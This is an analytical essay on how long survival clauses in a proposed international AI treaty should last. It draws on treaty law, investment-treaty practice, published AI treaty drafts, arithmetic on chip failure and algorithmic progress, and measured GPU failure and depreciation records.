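# Setting the length of AI treaty survival periods by chip ageing and algorithmic progress

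## Survival periods and what a departing state keeps

A survival period is the time after a state withdraws from a treaty during which specified obligations still bind it. Such periods are common in investment treaties, where lawyers call the provision a survival clause or a sunset clause. In arms control, however, a sunset is usually the date on which a limit lapses, as in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. No treaty yet limits the development of advanced artificial intelligence, but researchers have drafted some. A state that left such a treaty would still hold AI chips and trained models on the day its withdrawal took effect. A survival clause could keep them under inspection, or ban certain uses of them, for some years more. The number of years needed depends on how fast the chips and models lose the value that makes other states worry about them.

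### The default rule: exit ends the obligations

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 70(1), the end of a treaty "releases the parties from any obligation further to perform the treaty" but does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before it ended (English text in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987). Article 70(2) applies both rules to a state that withdraws from a multilateral treaty, from the date its withdrawal takes effect. The treaty continues among the other members.

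For an AI agreement, the release from further performance matters most. Allowing data centre inspections, capping the size of training runs and declaring new chips are all further performance, so these duties would end when a state left. The saving rule would preserve much less. If the state had already handed chips over to international custody, then on a plain reading its exit would not undo the transfer. But the treaty would stop covering chips still in the state's own buildings as soon as it left.

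Leaving is also procedurally easy. *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* (Helfer, 2019) describes the usual process. A foreign minister or other senior official sends the treaty's depositary a brief statement, usually without giving reasons, and the state waits out a notice period, often six months or one year. Unless the state revokes the notice, its future obligations then end, along with its membership in any institution the treaty created. A few treaties have no exit clause. For those, Helfer notes, the Vienna Convention presumes that states may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies the right. But great powers seldom give up the right to leave a treaty that closely affects their security, and both of the AI drafts discussed below explicitly grant a right of withdrawal.

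However, Article 70 applies unless "the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", and a survival clause is one way for a treaty to provide otherwise. The clause has to specify which obligations continue, what they apply to, and how long they last.

### Where ten, fifteen and twenty years come from

Nearly all the practice with survival periods comes from investment treaties, in which states promise to protect each other's investors, often with a right for the investor to take the host state to international arbitration. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, counted at least 2,625 such agreements in force at the end of 2024 (*The reform of international investment agreements*, 2025). Pohl's survey of 2,061 bilateral ones for the OECD (*Temporal Validity of International Investment Agreements*, 2013) found a fairly stable design. The treaty runs for an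 initial term and then renews itself, either indefinitely (60% of the sample) or for further fixed terms (32%). A state that wants to leave gives notice and waits for its denunciation to take effect. In most of the treaties, a survival period follows, during which the treaty still covers existing investments.

Under a survival clause, only investors who put money into the country before the treaty ended can go on relying on the treaty (Mehranvar, Brauch and colleagues, 2024). *Breaking Free*, their paper, describes such clauses as unique to investment treaties. That is slightly too strong, because some nuclear safeguards also outlast the arrangement that brought them in, but it is fair to say that a survival clause in an AI treaty would be borrowed from investment law.

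According to *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2020), a guide for governments, 56% of the investment treaties that UNCTAD has mapped have a ten-year survival clause and another 20% have a fifteen-year one. The Netherlands' 2019 model treaty also has a fifteen-year clause. The longest clauses protect investments for up to 25 years, according to UNCTAD. If a treaty has a ten-year initial term, a one-year notice period and a ten-year survival clause, a state needs roughly two decades from the treaty's entry into force to be free of all its obligations under it.

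The twenty-year figure comes from the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 multilateral agreement on energy trade and investment. Under Article 47(3), certain investments made before a state's withdrawal keep the treaty's protection, including access to arbitration, for 20 years. Italy's withdrawal took effect in 2016, so this protection lasts there until 2036. More than ten parties have since left or announced that they would, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union (Schaugg and Nikièma, 2024, *Model Inter Se Agreement to Neutralize the Survival Clause*). These parties object that the extended protection lets owners of oil fields and coal plants sue over climate policy long after a government has left the treaty.

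These periods reflect how long someone who invested in a country on the strength of a treaty should be able to rely on the treaty's rules, not how fast anything decays. The Energy Charter clause sets the same period for an oil field as for a coal-fired power station, and a typical bilateral clause sets one period for every kind of asset a foreigner might own. States negotiate the length. In one case in the 2020 guide, two states that were replacing their investment treaty with a trade agreement gave investors three years to bring old claims, which in effect cut the survival period to three years.

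A survival clause in an AI treaty would also serve a different purpose from one in an investment treaty, which protects the owner of an asset from the departing state. The AI clause would protect everyone else from what the departing state might do with its own assets. It therefore has no equivalent of the investor's time horizon, and a length copied from investment law would be right only by chance.

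Parties to a treaty can agree to switch off its survival clause, and they usually do when they end the treaty by consent. UNCTAD found that 94% of such terminations included a provision neutralising the clause, based on 206 treaties whose termination it could trace. The clause therefore mainly binds a state that leaves alone. Schaugg and Nikièma also want to let groups of Energy Charter states waive the clause among themselves. They consider this lawful because the treaty consists of reciprocal promises between pairs of states, though other lawyers dispute this. They contrast the Energy Charter with treaties whose obligations are owed to all members together, such as disarmament treaties. An AI agreement would be much more like a disarmament treaty. If their distinction holds, two members could not release each other from the survival period on their own, because every other member relies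 on it too.

### Chips, weights and training compute

What, then, would a departing state be holding? Chiefly two things, which differ a good deal in how easily anyone can control them.

An AI chip is a processor built to do very large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which developers wire together into clusters. The chips are expensive and specialised, and they come from a concentrated supply chain. For these reasons, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) centres its proposed treaty on chips, which states can find, count and monitor.

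During training, an automated process adjusts hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights determine how the model behaves, and the finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further. An inspector can seal a chip or drill a hole through it, but the file does not wear out, and its owner can copy it without anyone noticing.

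Drafters measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a cluster runs at 40% of that maximum, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes around 29,000 chip-days, equivalent to 1,000 chips running for a month or 10,000 chips for three days.

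A training threshold is a legal limit on that total. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and would require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. This is a strict limit. They put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal to train. An earlier draft, by Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has the same upper limit of 10^24 and starts regulation lower, at 10^21. (Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that would miss most current training, which uses shorter numbers. Technical definitions in treaties age as well.)

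A FLOP limit caps the computation used to train a model but does not directly cap what the model can do. Article III of Miotti's draft says that algorithmic progress will reduce the computing resources dangerous systems need over time. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit in their draft to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. A departing state's chips can also do more each year that methods improve, even with no change to the hardware.

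### How the published AI drafts handle exit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably cause human extinction. Under their proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence. Article XV covers withdrawal.

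The agreement has no end date. A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording also used in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It must give the coalition's technical body 12 months' notice. During those months it must cooperate with efforts to certify that, after leaving, it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems", including any above the thresholds. It must also give up its covered chip clusters (groups of chips under the treaty's controls) and other assets that could enable superintelligence, such as advanced chip-making equipment. It can either move them abroad to a place the coalition's Executive Council approves or permanently disable them. A web version of the text, *Article XV*, has the same terms but a different name for the supervisory body.

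Under the final paragraph, a state that has left remains subject, with no time limit, to what Article XII calls Protective Actions if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards superintelligence. Except in emergencies, these actions start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They can escalate to cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

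A survival clause leaves the asset in place and keeps the rules on it in force for a number of years. Article XV instead removes the asset before the state leaves, so a survival period over chips would be redundant for a state that complied in full. It backs this requirement with an open-ended threat. The drafters say these measures go beyond what they readily found in past withdrawal provisions.

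A government that is leaving in order to build a prohibited system has strong reason not to spend its last year as a member dismantling the means of building it. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb, came under Security Council sanctions and did not stop. If a state leaves with its chips, Article XV provides no option between diplomacy and coercion, and inspectors no longer have a right to be in its data centres. Members promise under Article XII not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals, but under the default rule a state that has left is no longer bound by that promise.

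Another gap is that Article XV does not mention model weights by name. It covers them only through the requirement that the state be unable to deploy dangerous systems. Removing the state's chips meets that requirement only while the state has no others. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both above the draft's limit, are already free to download, and no state could prove that it had kept no copy of such files. A departing state that later obtained chips could run any model it had saved.

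One of the drafters has said publicly that the team has no particular expertise in this area, and professed not to have much confidence in the specific withdrawal terms. The same drafter doubts that many states would want to leave, because members would be denying AI hardware to outsiders. The commentary on Article XV lists stronger measures the team chose not to include: kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licence, and data centres located in third countries, which could confiscate them.

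Miotti's draft is much closer to ordinary treaty practice. Under its Article XIII, a state may withdraw on the same "supreme interests" ground, must describe the extraordinary events in its notice, and ceases to be a party six months after the depositary receives it. The state need not dispose of anything during those six months, and the draft has no provisions for what follows, so Article 70 applies in full. A state could declare its large concentrations of advanced hardware under the treaty and, six months after giving notice, use all of that hardware for a training run above the cap.

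Neither exit article sets a survival period. They set only notice periods, 12 months in Scher and colleagues' draft and six in Miotti's. Scher and colleagues justify theirs by the time a state needs to carry out the removal, and cite the year's notice in the Outer Space Treaty and the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti gives no reason for six months. Neither period is based on how long chips last, how fast newer ones overtake them or how quickly a model becomes outdated. This omission is curious because both drafts provide for updating their thresholds, though not their exit terms, as technology changes. Miotti would have members review the thresholds at least once a year. Scher and colleagues want a review conference every three years, add that even this may be too slow, and let their technical body revise definitions in between.

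There is a practical case for filling the gap with a number of years. Some governments might refuse to join a treaty that required them to give up every large cluster permanently if they withdrew. They might accept one that let a departing state keep its chips, with inspectors retaining access until the stock no longer mattered much. The Energy Charter Treaty provides a precedent for twenty years, though periods of two or five years seem at first to suit the industry's pace better. Which of the three, if any, matches how quickly the chips and weights a state keeps at exit become obsolete?

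## What it means for chips and models to lose strategic value

An AI chip's resale price is a poor guide to what a state leaving the treaty could do with it. A chip can lose most of its resale price and still perform as many operations per second as it did when new, because the price falls when newer chips do more work for the same money. If a treaty cut off the supply of new chips, old ones might become more expensive even as they wore out.

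Relative value is what a stock of chips or models is worth compared with what rivals hold at the same time. It is the right measure when other states fear that the departing state will gain a military or economic advantage over them. Absolute value is what the stock can do, regardless of what rivals hold. It matters when states fear that a prohibited system will exist at all, because a state that loses control of a dangerous system endangers everyone, and better systems elsewhere may not protect them.

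Scher and colleagues care mainly about absolute value. In defending their draft treaty, they argue that existing chips need to be tracked down even if new production will soon far outnumber them, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just their share of the world total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) connects the choice between absolute and relative value to how much inspectors must watch. If an agreement concerns only the highest capabilities at a given time, watching the largest holders of chips may be enough. If it concerns a fixed level of capability, inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, because better methods let fewer chips reach that level. At the rate of progress the paper cites, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years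 later.

### The arithmetic of decay

Let C0 be the number of working chips a state holds at exit, in H100-equivalents. If they fail at a constant rate, the working stock after t years is

C(t) = C0·exp(−δt)

where δ is the yearly failure rate and exp is the exponential function. With δ at 0.1, an invented figure, about 90% of the chips still work after one year and 61% after five.

Effective compute adjusts that stock for better methods:

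E(t) = C(t)·a^t

The factor a is how much the algorithmic progress available to the holder multiplies the work each chip can do per year. If a is 2, each working chip does the work of two after one year and of four after two years. If a is 1, methods do not improve. E(t) is therefore the number of chips that would be needed to do the same work using the methods of the exit date.

Putting the first formula into the second gives E(t) = C0·exp((ln a − δ)t), where ln a is the natural logarithm of a. Effective compute rises whenever ln a is greater than δ, even though chips keep failing. With δ at 0.1, the break-even value of a is 1.105, so an improvement of 10.5% a year offsets the failures. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about threefold a year. At that rate, two-thirds of the surviving chips would have to fail every year to keep the stock's absolute value level.

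The same condition follows from *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth by the research institute Epoch AI. In its equation for effective compute, software progress and new hardware raise the total, and depreciation lowers it. If a state can buy no new chips, the hardware term is zero, so its effective compute grows at the rate of software progress minus the rate of depreciation. The state still benefits from better software, which improves every chip it already has, but not from better hardware, which it would have to buy.

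However, the depreciation rate in *GATE* is not suitable for δ. Epoch AI puts it at around 30% a year, which combines physical degradation with obsolescence. Using it would treat a chip that newer chips have outclassed as if it had stopped working.

Obsolescence belongs in the relative share, R(t), which is the stock's effective compute divided by that of its rivals. Suppose the rivals start with K0 working chips, their stock grows at a continuous yearly rate g after they replace failures, and their methods improve by a factor b each year. Then

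R(t) = (C0/K0)·exp(−(δ + g)t)·(a/b)^t

If everyone has the same methods, a equals b, so the last factor is 1 and algorithmic progress cancels out. The share then falls at the rate δ + g, however fast methods improve. Shared algorithmic progress can therefore multiply what an old cluster can do without slowing its relative decline.

A half-life is the time a quantity takes to halve. The working stock has a half-life of ln 2/δ, which is about seven years when δ is 0.1. The relative share with common methods has a half-life of ln 2/(δ + g). Effective compute has a half-life only when δ is greater than ln a. When δ is smaller, it grows and has a doubling time instead, so there is no date by which it will have decayed in absolute terms.

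Model weights keep the capability they have at exit, but their relative value falls as rivals train better models. Their absolute value can even rise if the state has spare chips, because a model often performs better with more computation on each task. In *GATE*, a ten- to hundredfold increase in this run-time computation can substitute for roughly ten times as much training, but only within limits. Beyond those limits, more run-time computation cannot make up for a model that is too small for the task.

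### Breakout time and replacement time

Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce a prohibited system with what it already holds, counted from when it decides to try. A rough formula is W/E(t), where W is the work the system requires, measured in chip-years using the methods available at the exit date. This ignores chip failures and new methods during the run, and the time needed to prepare data and fix mistakes.

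The draft treaty uses a worked example to justify letting people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. On its assumptions, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. The draft describes two years as impractical for a cheat. But if methods improved threefold a year, the same chips could, a year later, match the result of today's two-year run in eight months. After two years they would need less than three months, and the run would stay within the FLOP limit.

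*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a related effect for two countries that agree to pause AI development. The paper distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. The capability gap is the difference in what the two sides' systems can do. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. In the main example, the follower starts with a calendar lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. Both sides keep the pause, so the capability gap stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. After one year of pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up in secret, and after two years, 5.7 months.

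These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the six and 12 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Breakout time in Gan's example also shrinks because the stock of chips grows, whereas a departing state's stock would be frozen. Better algorithms would still shorten that state's breakout time, but inspectors who counted its chips every year would see only a slowly shrinking cluster.

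Replacement time is how long a departing state would need to replace the restricted stock with chips the survival clause does not cover. It limits what the clause can achieve. If a state can assemble an equivalent cluster in a year, restricting the old one delays it by about a year, even if the clause runs for much longer.

Estimates of replacement time depend heavily on whether the state can get chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a country that already has enough chips and is starting to build. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months. Finke uses these figures to recommend a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that members have time to respond to such a country. Scher and colleagues suggest that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the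 world had decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them. The treaty they propose does not go that far, so replacement time under it would depend on how well members kept chips away from outsiders.

### One cluster in three situations

In this example with invented numbers, a departing state holds 1,000 chips and its rivals hold 10,000. Chips fail at a rate of 0.1 a year. A prohibited system would take 4,000 chip-years with the methods known at exit, so breakout time starts at four years.

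In the first situation, the departing state puts its cluster into storage. Methods double in efficiency each year, and the state can use them too, but its rivals also double their working chips each year. In the second, the remaining parties keep their limits on training, research and chip supply and only replace chips that fail, and the departing state makes no algorithmic progress either. In the third, the rivals remain restrained while the departing state alone doubles the efficiency of its methods each year.

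| | Working chips | Effective compute | Rivals' effective compute | Relative share | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At exit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 4 years |
| Three years on, everyone advances | 741 | 5,900 | 640,000 | 0.9% | 8 months |
| Three years on, restrained frontier | 741 | 741 | 10,000 | 7.4% | 5.4 years |
| Three years on, only the departing state advances | 741 | 5,900 | 10,000 | 59% | 8 months |

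When everyone advances, the cluster's relative share halves about every ten months. A government could reasonably let the restrictions lapse after a few years if it is worried about military balance, but not if it is worried about the prohibited system, because the cluster is six times closer to producing one than it was at exit. Storing the chips does not prevent this, because the state can install the latest methods on the day it takes the chips out.

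This situation can arise while the treaty is still in force because, as Finke notes, algorithms and training data could still improve under a cap on training compute alone. Restraining the frontier therefore also requires limits on research. Scher and colleagues include such limits in their draft, though they describe them as normally a bad idea.

Where those limits hold, the cluster loses value only as chips fail. Its relative share has a half-life of about seven years, so after a two-year survival period the state would still hold most of the share it had at exit. The period allows time for inspection or diplomacy, but it is too short for the threat to pass.

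If only the departing state advances, delay makes both kinds of value rise. If its efficiency doubled every year, the cluster would match all of the rivals' effective compute in just under four years. That rate is probably too fast for a state working alone, because research needs chips and people, and the state would have nobody at the frontier to copy from. In Gan's main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, although this figure follows from the scenario's assumptions and nobody has measured it. If efficiency instead grew by 30% a year, the state's share would still rise from 10% to 16% in three years, and its breakout time would fall to two and a half years. A survival clause that covered the chips but left research unrestricted would not prevent this.

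### Wider access and a continuing lead

The split between relative and absolute value closely parallels one in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which examines who gains when training gets cheaper. The paper expresses a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on training. Better hardware provides more operations per dollar, and better algorithms provide more performance per operation.

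Two effects follow. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance over time, which also helps large investors. In the paper's illustration, a large developer reaches a new capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and then an individual. By then the large developer has moved on to something better.

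This supports the cancellation in the formula for relative share, because progress that everyone can use raises absolute capability without closing the gap. It also means that a state that leaves the treaty with a cluster too small for a dangerous capability may only need to wait for algorithms to improve.

The analysis by Pilz and colleagues also differs from the treaty case in other ways. They hold spending constant, so their actors benefit from both cheaper hardware and better algorithms, while a state confined to its old chips benefits only from better algorithms. They also start by assuming equal access to improvements, then relax that assumption. Leading companies now publish much less than before. OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If a departing state has to find such methods for itself, its a is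 smaller than its rivals' b, and its relative share falls faster than the common-methods formula implies.

The usefulness of a given share of effective compute also depends on the task. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, near which extra capability adds little. For example, programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Near such a ceiling, a state with 1% of its rivals' effective compute might do a task almost as well as they do. But in direct contests such as financial trading, a small lead can bring most of the reward, so an old stock could lose its relative value long before its share of effective compute became small.

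Pilz and colleagues add that leaders may be able to use their better models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. This would make relative value a reasonable guide to danger in cybersecurity. They doubt that such defence works in every field. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. For biological weapons, then, a large lead over the departing state would give little protection, and absolute value is the safer measure.

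### Thresholds

These formulas describe smooth curves, but strategic value may jump at a threshold, such as the effective compute needed to train a system that can design a pathogen. Doubling a cluster's effective compute would then matter to other states only if it took the cluster past the threshold. On this view a half-life is meaningless, because halving a stock of compute may remove all of its strategic value if the stock was just sufficient, or none if it was ample.

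Pilz and colleagues note that language models have shown large jumps in abilities such as three-digit addition after small increases in training compute, but that most such thresholds are gradual when examined closely. The ability to write coherent text, for example, improved quickly but continuously. In *GATE*, AI automates no additional tasks until effective compute reaches a starting threshold, after which the share of tasks automated rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Epoch AI chose this shape for simplicity, so it is not independent evidence that capabilities develop that way.

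The formulas still apply when strategic value jumps at a threshold, because they describe the inputs and the threshold only fixes the level of input that matters. If E* is the effective compute at which a stock becomes dangerous, a stock whose effective compute is growing reaches it after ln(E*/C0)/(ln a − δ) years. For example, if a breakout is practical only once it takes a year or less, the invented cluster, with methods doubling yearly, crosses that threshold two years and four months after exit. A two-year survival period would therefore expire four months too early.

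The harder problem is that nobody knows the value of E*. Scher and colleagues say that the scale of training that would produce dangerous capabilities is unknown, and they set their limits low for that reason. The crossing date depends on the logarithm of E*, which somewhat limits the effect of an error. In the example, an error of a factor of two in E* moves the crossing date by 14 months, and an error of a factor of ten moves it by just under four years. Errors of this size are tolerable in a twenty-year survival period but would defeat the purpose of a two-year one. Progress can also come in jumps, which would bring the crossing date forward with little warning.

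Relative value also has a threshold, the lead at which one side can impose its will. Gan shows that the stability of an agreement between equally capable countries depends on this threshold, because any secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead. If a six-month lead is enough, the monitoring needed to deter cheating always costs more than cooperation is worth. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can last about a year, and if it takes 18 months, nearly two years.

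Overtaking a rival may not secure a lasting lead. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating benefits the follower in that example only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

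## How long AI chips keep working and keep earning

The examples above assumed that about one chip in ten fails each year. Finding the real rate is hard, partly because people mean different things by a chip's lifespan. Its working life is how long it physically functions, and only this determines the failure rate δ. Its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run, and its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner writes off the purchase price. These can differ by years, since a company may throw out a working chip because a newer one would make better use of the same electricity, or keep renting out a chip it wrote off long ago.

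Measured records suggest that data centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work) last much longer than one estimate reported by Tom's Hardware, of one to two years under normal cloud use and three at most. If that estimate were right, a survival period for chips would be almost pointless. An investor had posted it online and attributed it to an architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, but the site could not verify the person's name.

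### Interruptions and dead chips

Meta used H100 GPUs to train Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. According to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*, Meta ran 16,384 of them for 54 days and recorded 419 unexpected component failures, or about one every three hours. The GPUs or their onboard memory caused half of the failures.

The rate looks high because the cluster was so large. In a training run of this kind the chips work in lockstep, so a fault in any one of them can stop all the others. Spread over all the chips, the roughly 210 chip-related failures amount to one per H100 every 11 or 12 years, or about 9% of the chips a year. Even 9% is too high an estimate of δ, because operators can often clear a fault by resetting the chip or restarting its server, without replacing the chip.

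In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied such faults using the error logs of Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Their data cover 448 A100s (the H100's predecessor) over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, for a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. When a chip logged the same error repeatedly within seconds, they counted it once.

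The A100s logged 8,863 errors in the unit that manages access to memory, and the H100s logged 1,737. Software bugs as well as faulty hardware can cause these errors. The links between A100s failed 1,922 times, while those between H100s did not fail. The usual remedy for a link failure was a reset or an engineer's attention.

Errors that might indicate physical damage were much rarer. The A100s had 34 memory errors that the chip could not correct, or one per chip every 32 years, and the H100s had 24, or one per chip every ten years. Cui and colleagues suspect that the H100 has a higher error rate because it has more memory. Even these errors seldom make a chip unusable, because both models have spare rows of memory and can swap one in for a faulty row at the next reset. The swap worked in all 34 cases on the A100s and in 16 of the 24 on the H100s. With other safeguards included, the H100s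 recovered from 92% of these errors. Recovery can be slow, and in one case the server could not accept new jobs for 19 hours.

An error total can also come almost entirely from one bad chip. An earlier version of the paper covers 848 GPUs of the A100's generation and reports 38,905 memory errors of one type, 99% of them from a single GPU. Two other serious types of memory fault affected six and four of the 848 GPUs, mostly while staff were still testing Delta before normal service began. According to the paper, staff probably replaced these GPUs afterwards, which would be about 1% of the stock at most.

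Delta's GPU servers were available more than 99% of the time. That is not enough for very large jobs, and Cui and colleagues estimate that to keep such a job running 99.9% of the time, an operator would need 5% more GPUs than the job itself requires. This is a small overhead for a departing state. But the data cover only two and a half years for the A100s and five months for the H100s, too short a time to show what happens as chips age.

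### Titan's corroded resistors

The best record of ageing GPUs comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It ran from 2012 until the summer of 2019, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers Titan's 18,688 GPUs over more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation.

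Titan's GPUs failed in two main ways. Some "fell off the bus", meaning the rest of the computer lost contact with them. Others had double-bit errors, memory corruption that the chip could detect but not repair. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper that reuses the Titan data, counts only each GPU's first failure. In a cleaned set of 19,319 GPUs, 1,127 first failed by falling off the bus and 3,093 with a double-bit error.

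About 22% of the GPUs therefore had a first failure of either kind. Dividing those failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives a rate of roughly 4% a year. The figure is approximate because the two papers may have cleaned the data differently. It also counts first failures, not all of which required a new GPU.

Titan's GPUs also failed for an unusual reason. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they began to fail in 2016 because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their circuit boards. Heat made failure more likely, and GPUs far from the cool air failed more often. Titan went through three rounds of rework over its lifetime. The resistor was a minor component, and the same processors with a different one might have failed much less often.

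*GATE* draws on Titan for its 30% depreciation rate, but that rate is too high to be even Titan's failure rate. It would leave only 22% of the chips working after five years, whereas 78% of the GPUs in the cleaned data never had a first failure of either main type. The difference is partly because Epoch AI included obsolescence in the rate. Titan also had a manufacturing weakness that newer chips may not share.

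Titan casts doubt on the decay formulas' assumption that chips fail at a constant rate. It had relatively few failures for about three years, then a wave of them. A state leaving the treaty would probably hold thousands of identical chips, which could also share a hidden weakness. Other states could not count on a similar wave, because nobody would know about the weakness until the chips started failing. The departing state might also be able to repair the boards, as Oak Ridge did.

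Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the DumpsterCluster from 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s, a model first sold in 2018, and ran it for a year. They resolved 50 of its 58 incidents by resetting a connection or restarting software. For the other eight, they had to replace five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU.

They convert this into a yearly device failure rate of 6.25% by dividing all eight hardware failures by the number of GPUs. Only one of the eight was a GPU failure, so the rate for GPUs alone was one in 128, or 0.8%. Because this estimate rests on a single failure, the true rate could be as high as 4%. They had also stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected unsuitable ones, which makes the record look better. A government could screen its own stock the same way.

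On this evidence, δ is probably between about 1% and 9% a year, and the 0.1 in the earlier examples was slightly too high. A stock of chips takes 17 years to halve at 4% a year and just under eight at 9%. The oldest of these chips had been on the market for about eight years, so any estimate for a twenty-year survival period is an extrapolation, which is risky if chips fail faster as they age.

### Why operators retire working chips

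Goedecke, a blogger who disputes the claim that GPUs last only a few years, says that Titan could have kept running when it was shut down, but that the money and maintenance effort did more good in its successor, Summit. Commercial operators can replace their machines even sooner. Cao and colleagues put the typical time from delivery to retirement at around three years, which matches the usual warranty.

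Public research centres keep chips for longer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that GPUs at Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, do intensive work for five or six years, running 85–94% of the time, and then move to lighter duties for several more. The study therefore spreads the carbon emissions from manufacturing the GPUs over ten years. For Jean Zay's H100s, which arrived in 2024, ten years is a forecast based on how the centre used earlier equipment. The centre could not operate this way if GPUs normally failed after two years at 60–70% utilisation.

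Google seems to have had a similar experience with TPUs, the AI chips it designs. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) say that it still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Cloud companies eventually stop offering very old models, but at different times. Trail of Bits' *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024) reports that Google and Microsoft had dropped ten-year-old server GPUs from their clouds while Amazon had not, and that these GPUs still worked. WhiteFiber's *Understanding GPU Lifecycle* says that IBM and Google went on renting out the P100, a chip from 2016. WhiteFiber sells GPU computing, so it benefits if investors believe that chips last.

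Old chips become harder to maintain. Once the warranty ends, the owner has to diagnose faults and find spare parts. New software may also no longer suit the hardware. Cao and colleagues wrote their own program for running models on V100s because the standard packages work best with the faster connections between newer chips. They warn that owners without vendor support must either have in-house expertise or accept losing more devices.

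A state that had left an AI treaty would have these problems too, and they would probably be worse because the remaining members would try to stop it from buying parts. It could strip some servers to repair others, but its stock would then shrink faster than from chip failures alone. It would also need engineers who could maintain old software. A government determined enough to leave the treaty could probably keep up both the repairs and the software for some years.

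### The dispute over six-year write-offs

When a company buys a chip, its accounts spread the cost over the chip's expected useful life. For a $30,000 chip, the yearly expense is $5,000 on a six-year schedule and $10,000 on a three-year schedule. A longer schedule therefore makes current profits look higher, although the company has spent the same amount.

The big cloud companies lengthened their depreciation schedules before the AI boom. According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all using about six years by 2023. But Amazon uses six years for networking equipment and five for servers. Microsoft's annual report gives only a range of two to six years, so theCUBE Research assumed six. SiliconANGLE estimates that changing the assumption by one year across a trillion dollars' worth of GPUs could move operating profits by tens of billions of dollars.

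Investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, is among the critics who think companies are writing off AI chips too slowly. Nvidia replies that chips no longer competitive for training can be used for inference (running finished models for users) and later for general scientific computing. In SiliconANGLE's version of this argument, chips spend their first one or two years on training, their third and fourth on inference, and later years on less demanding work.

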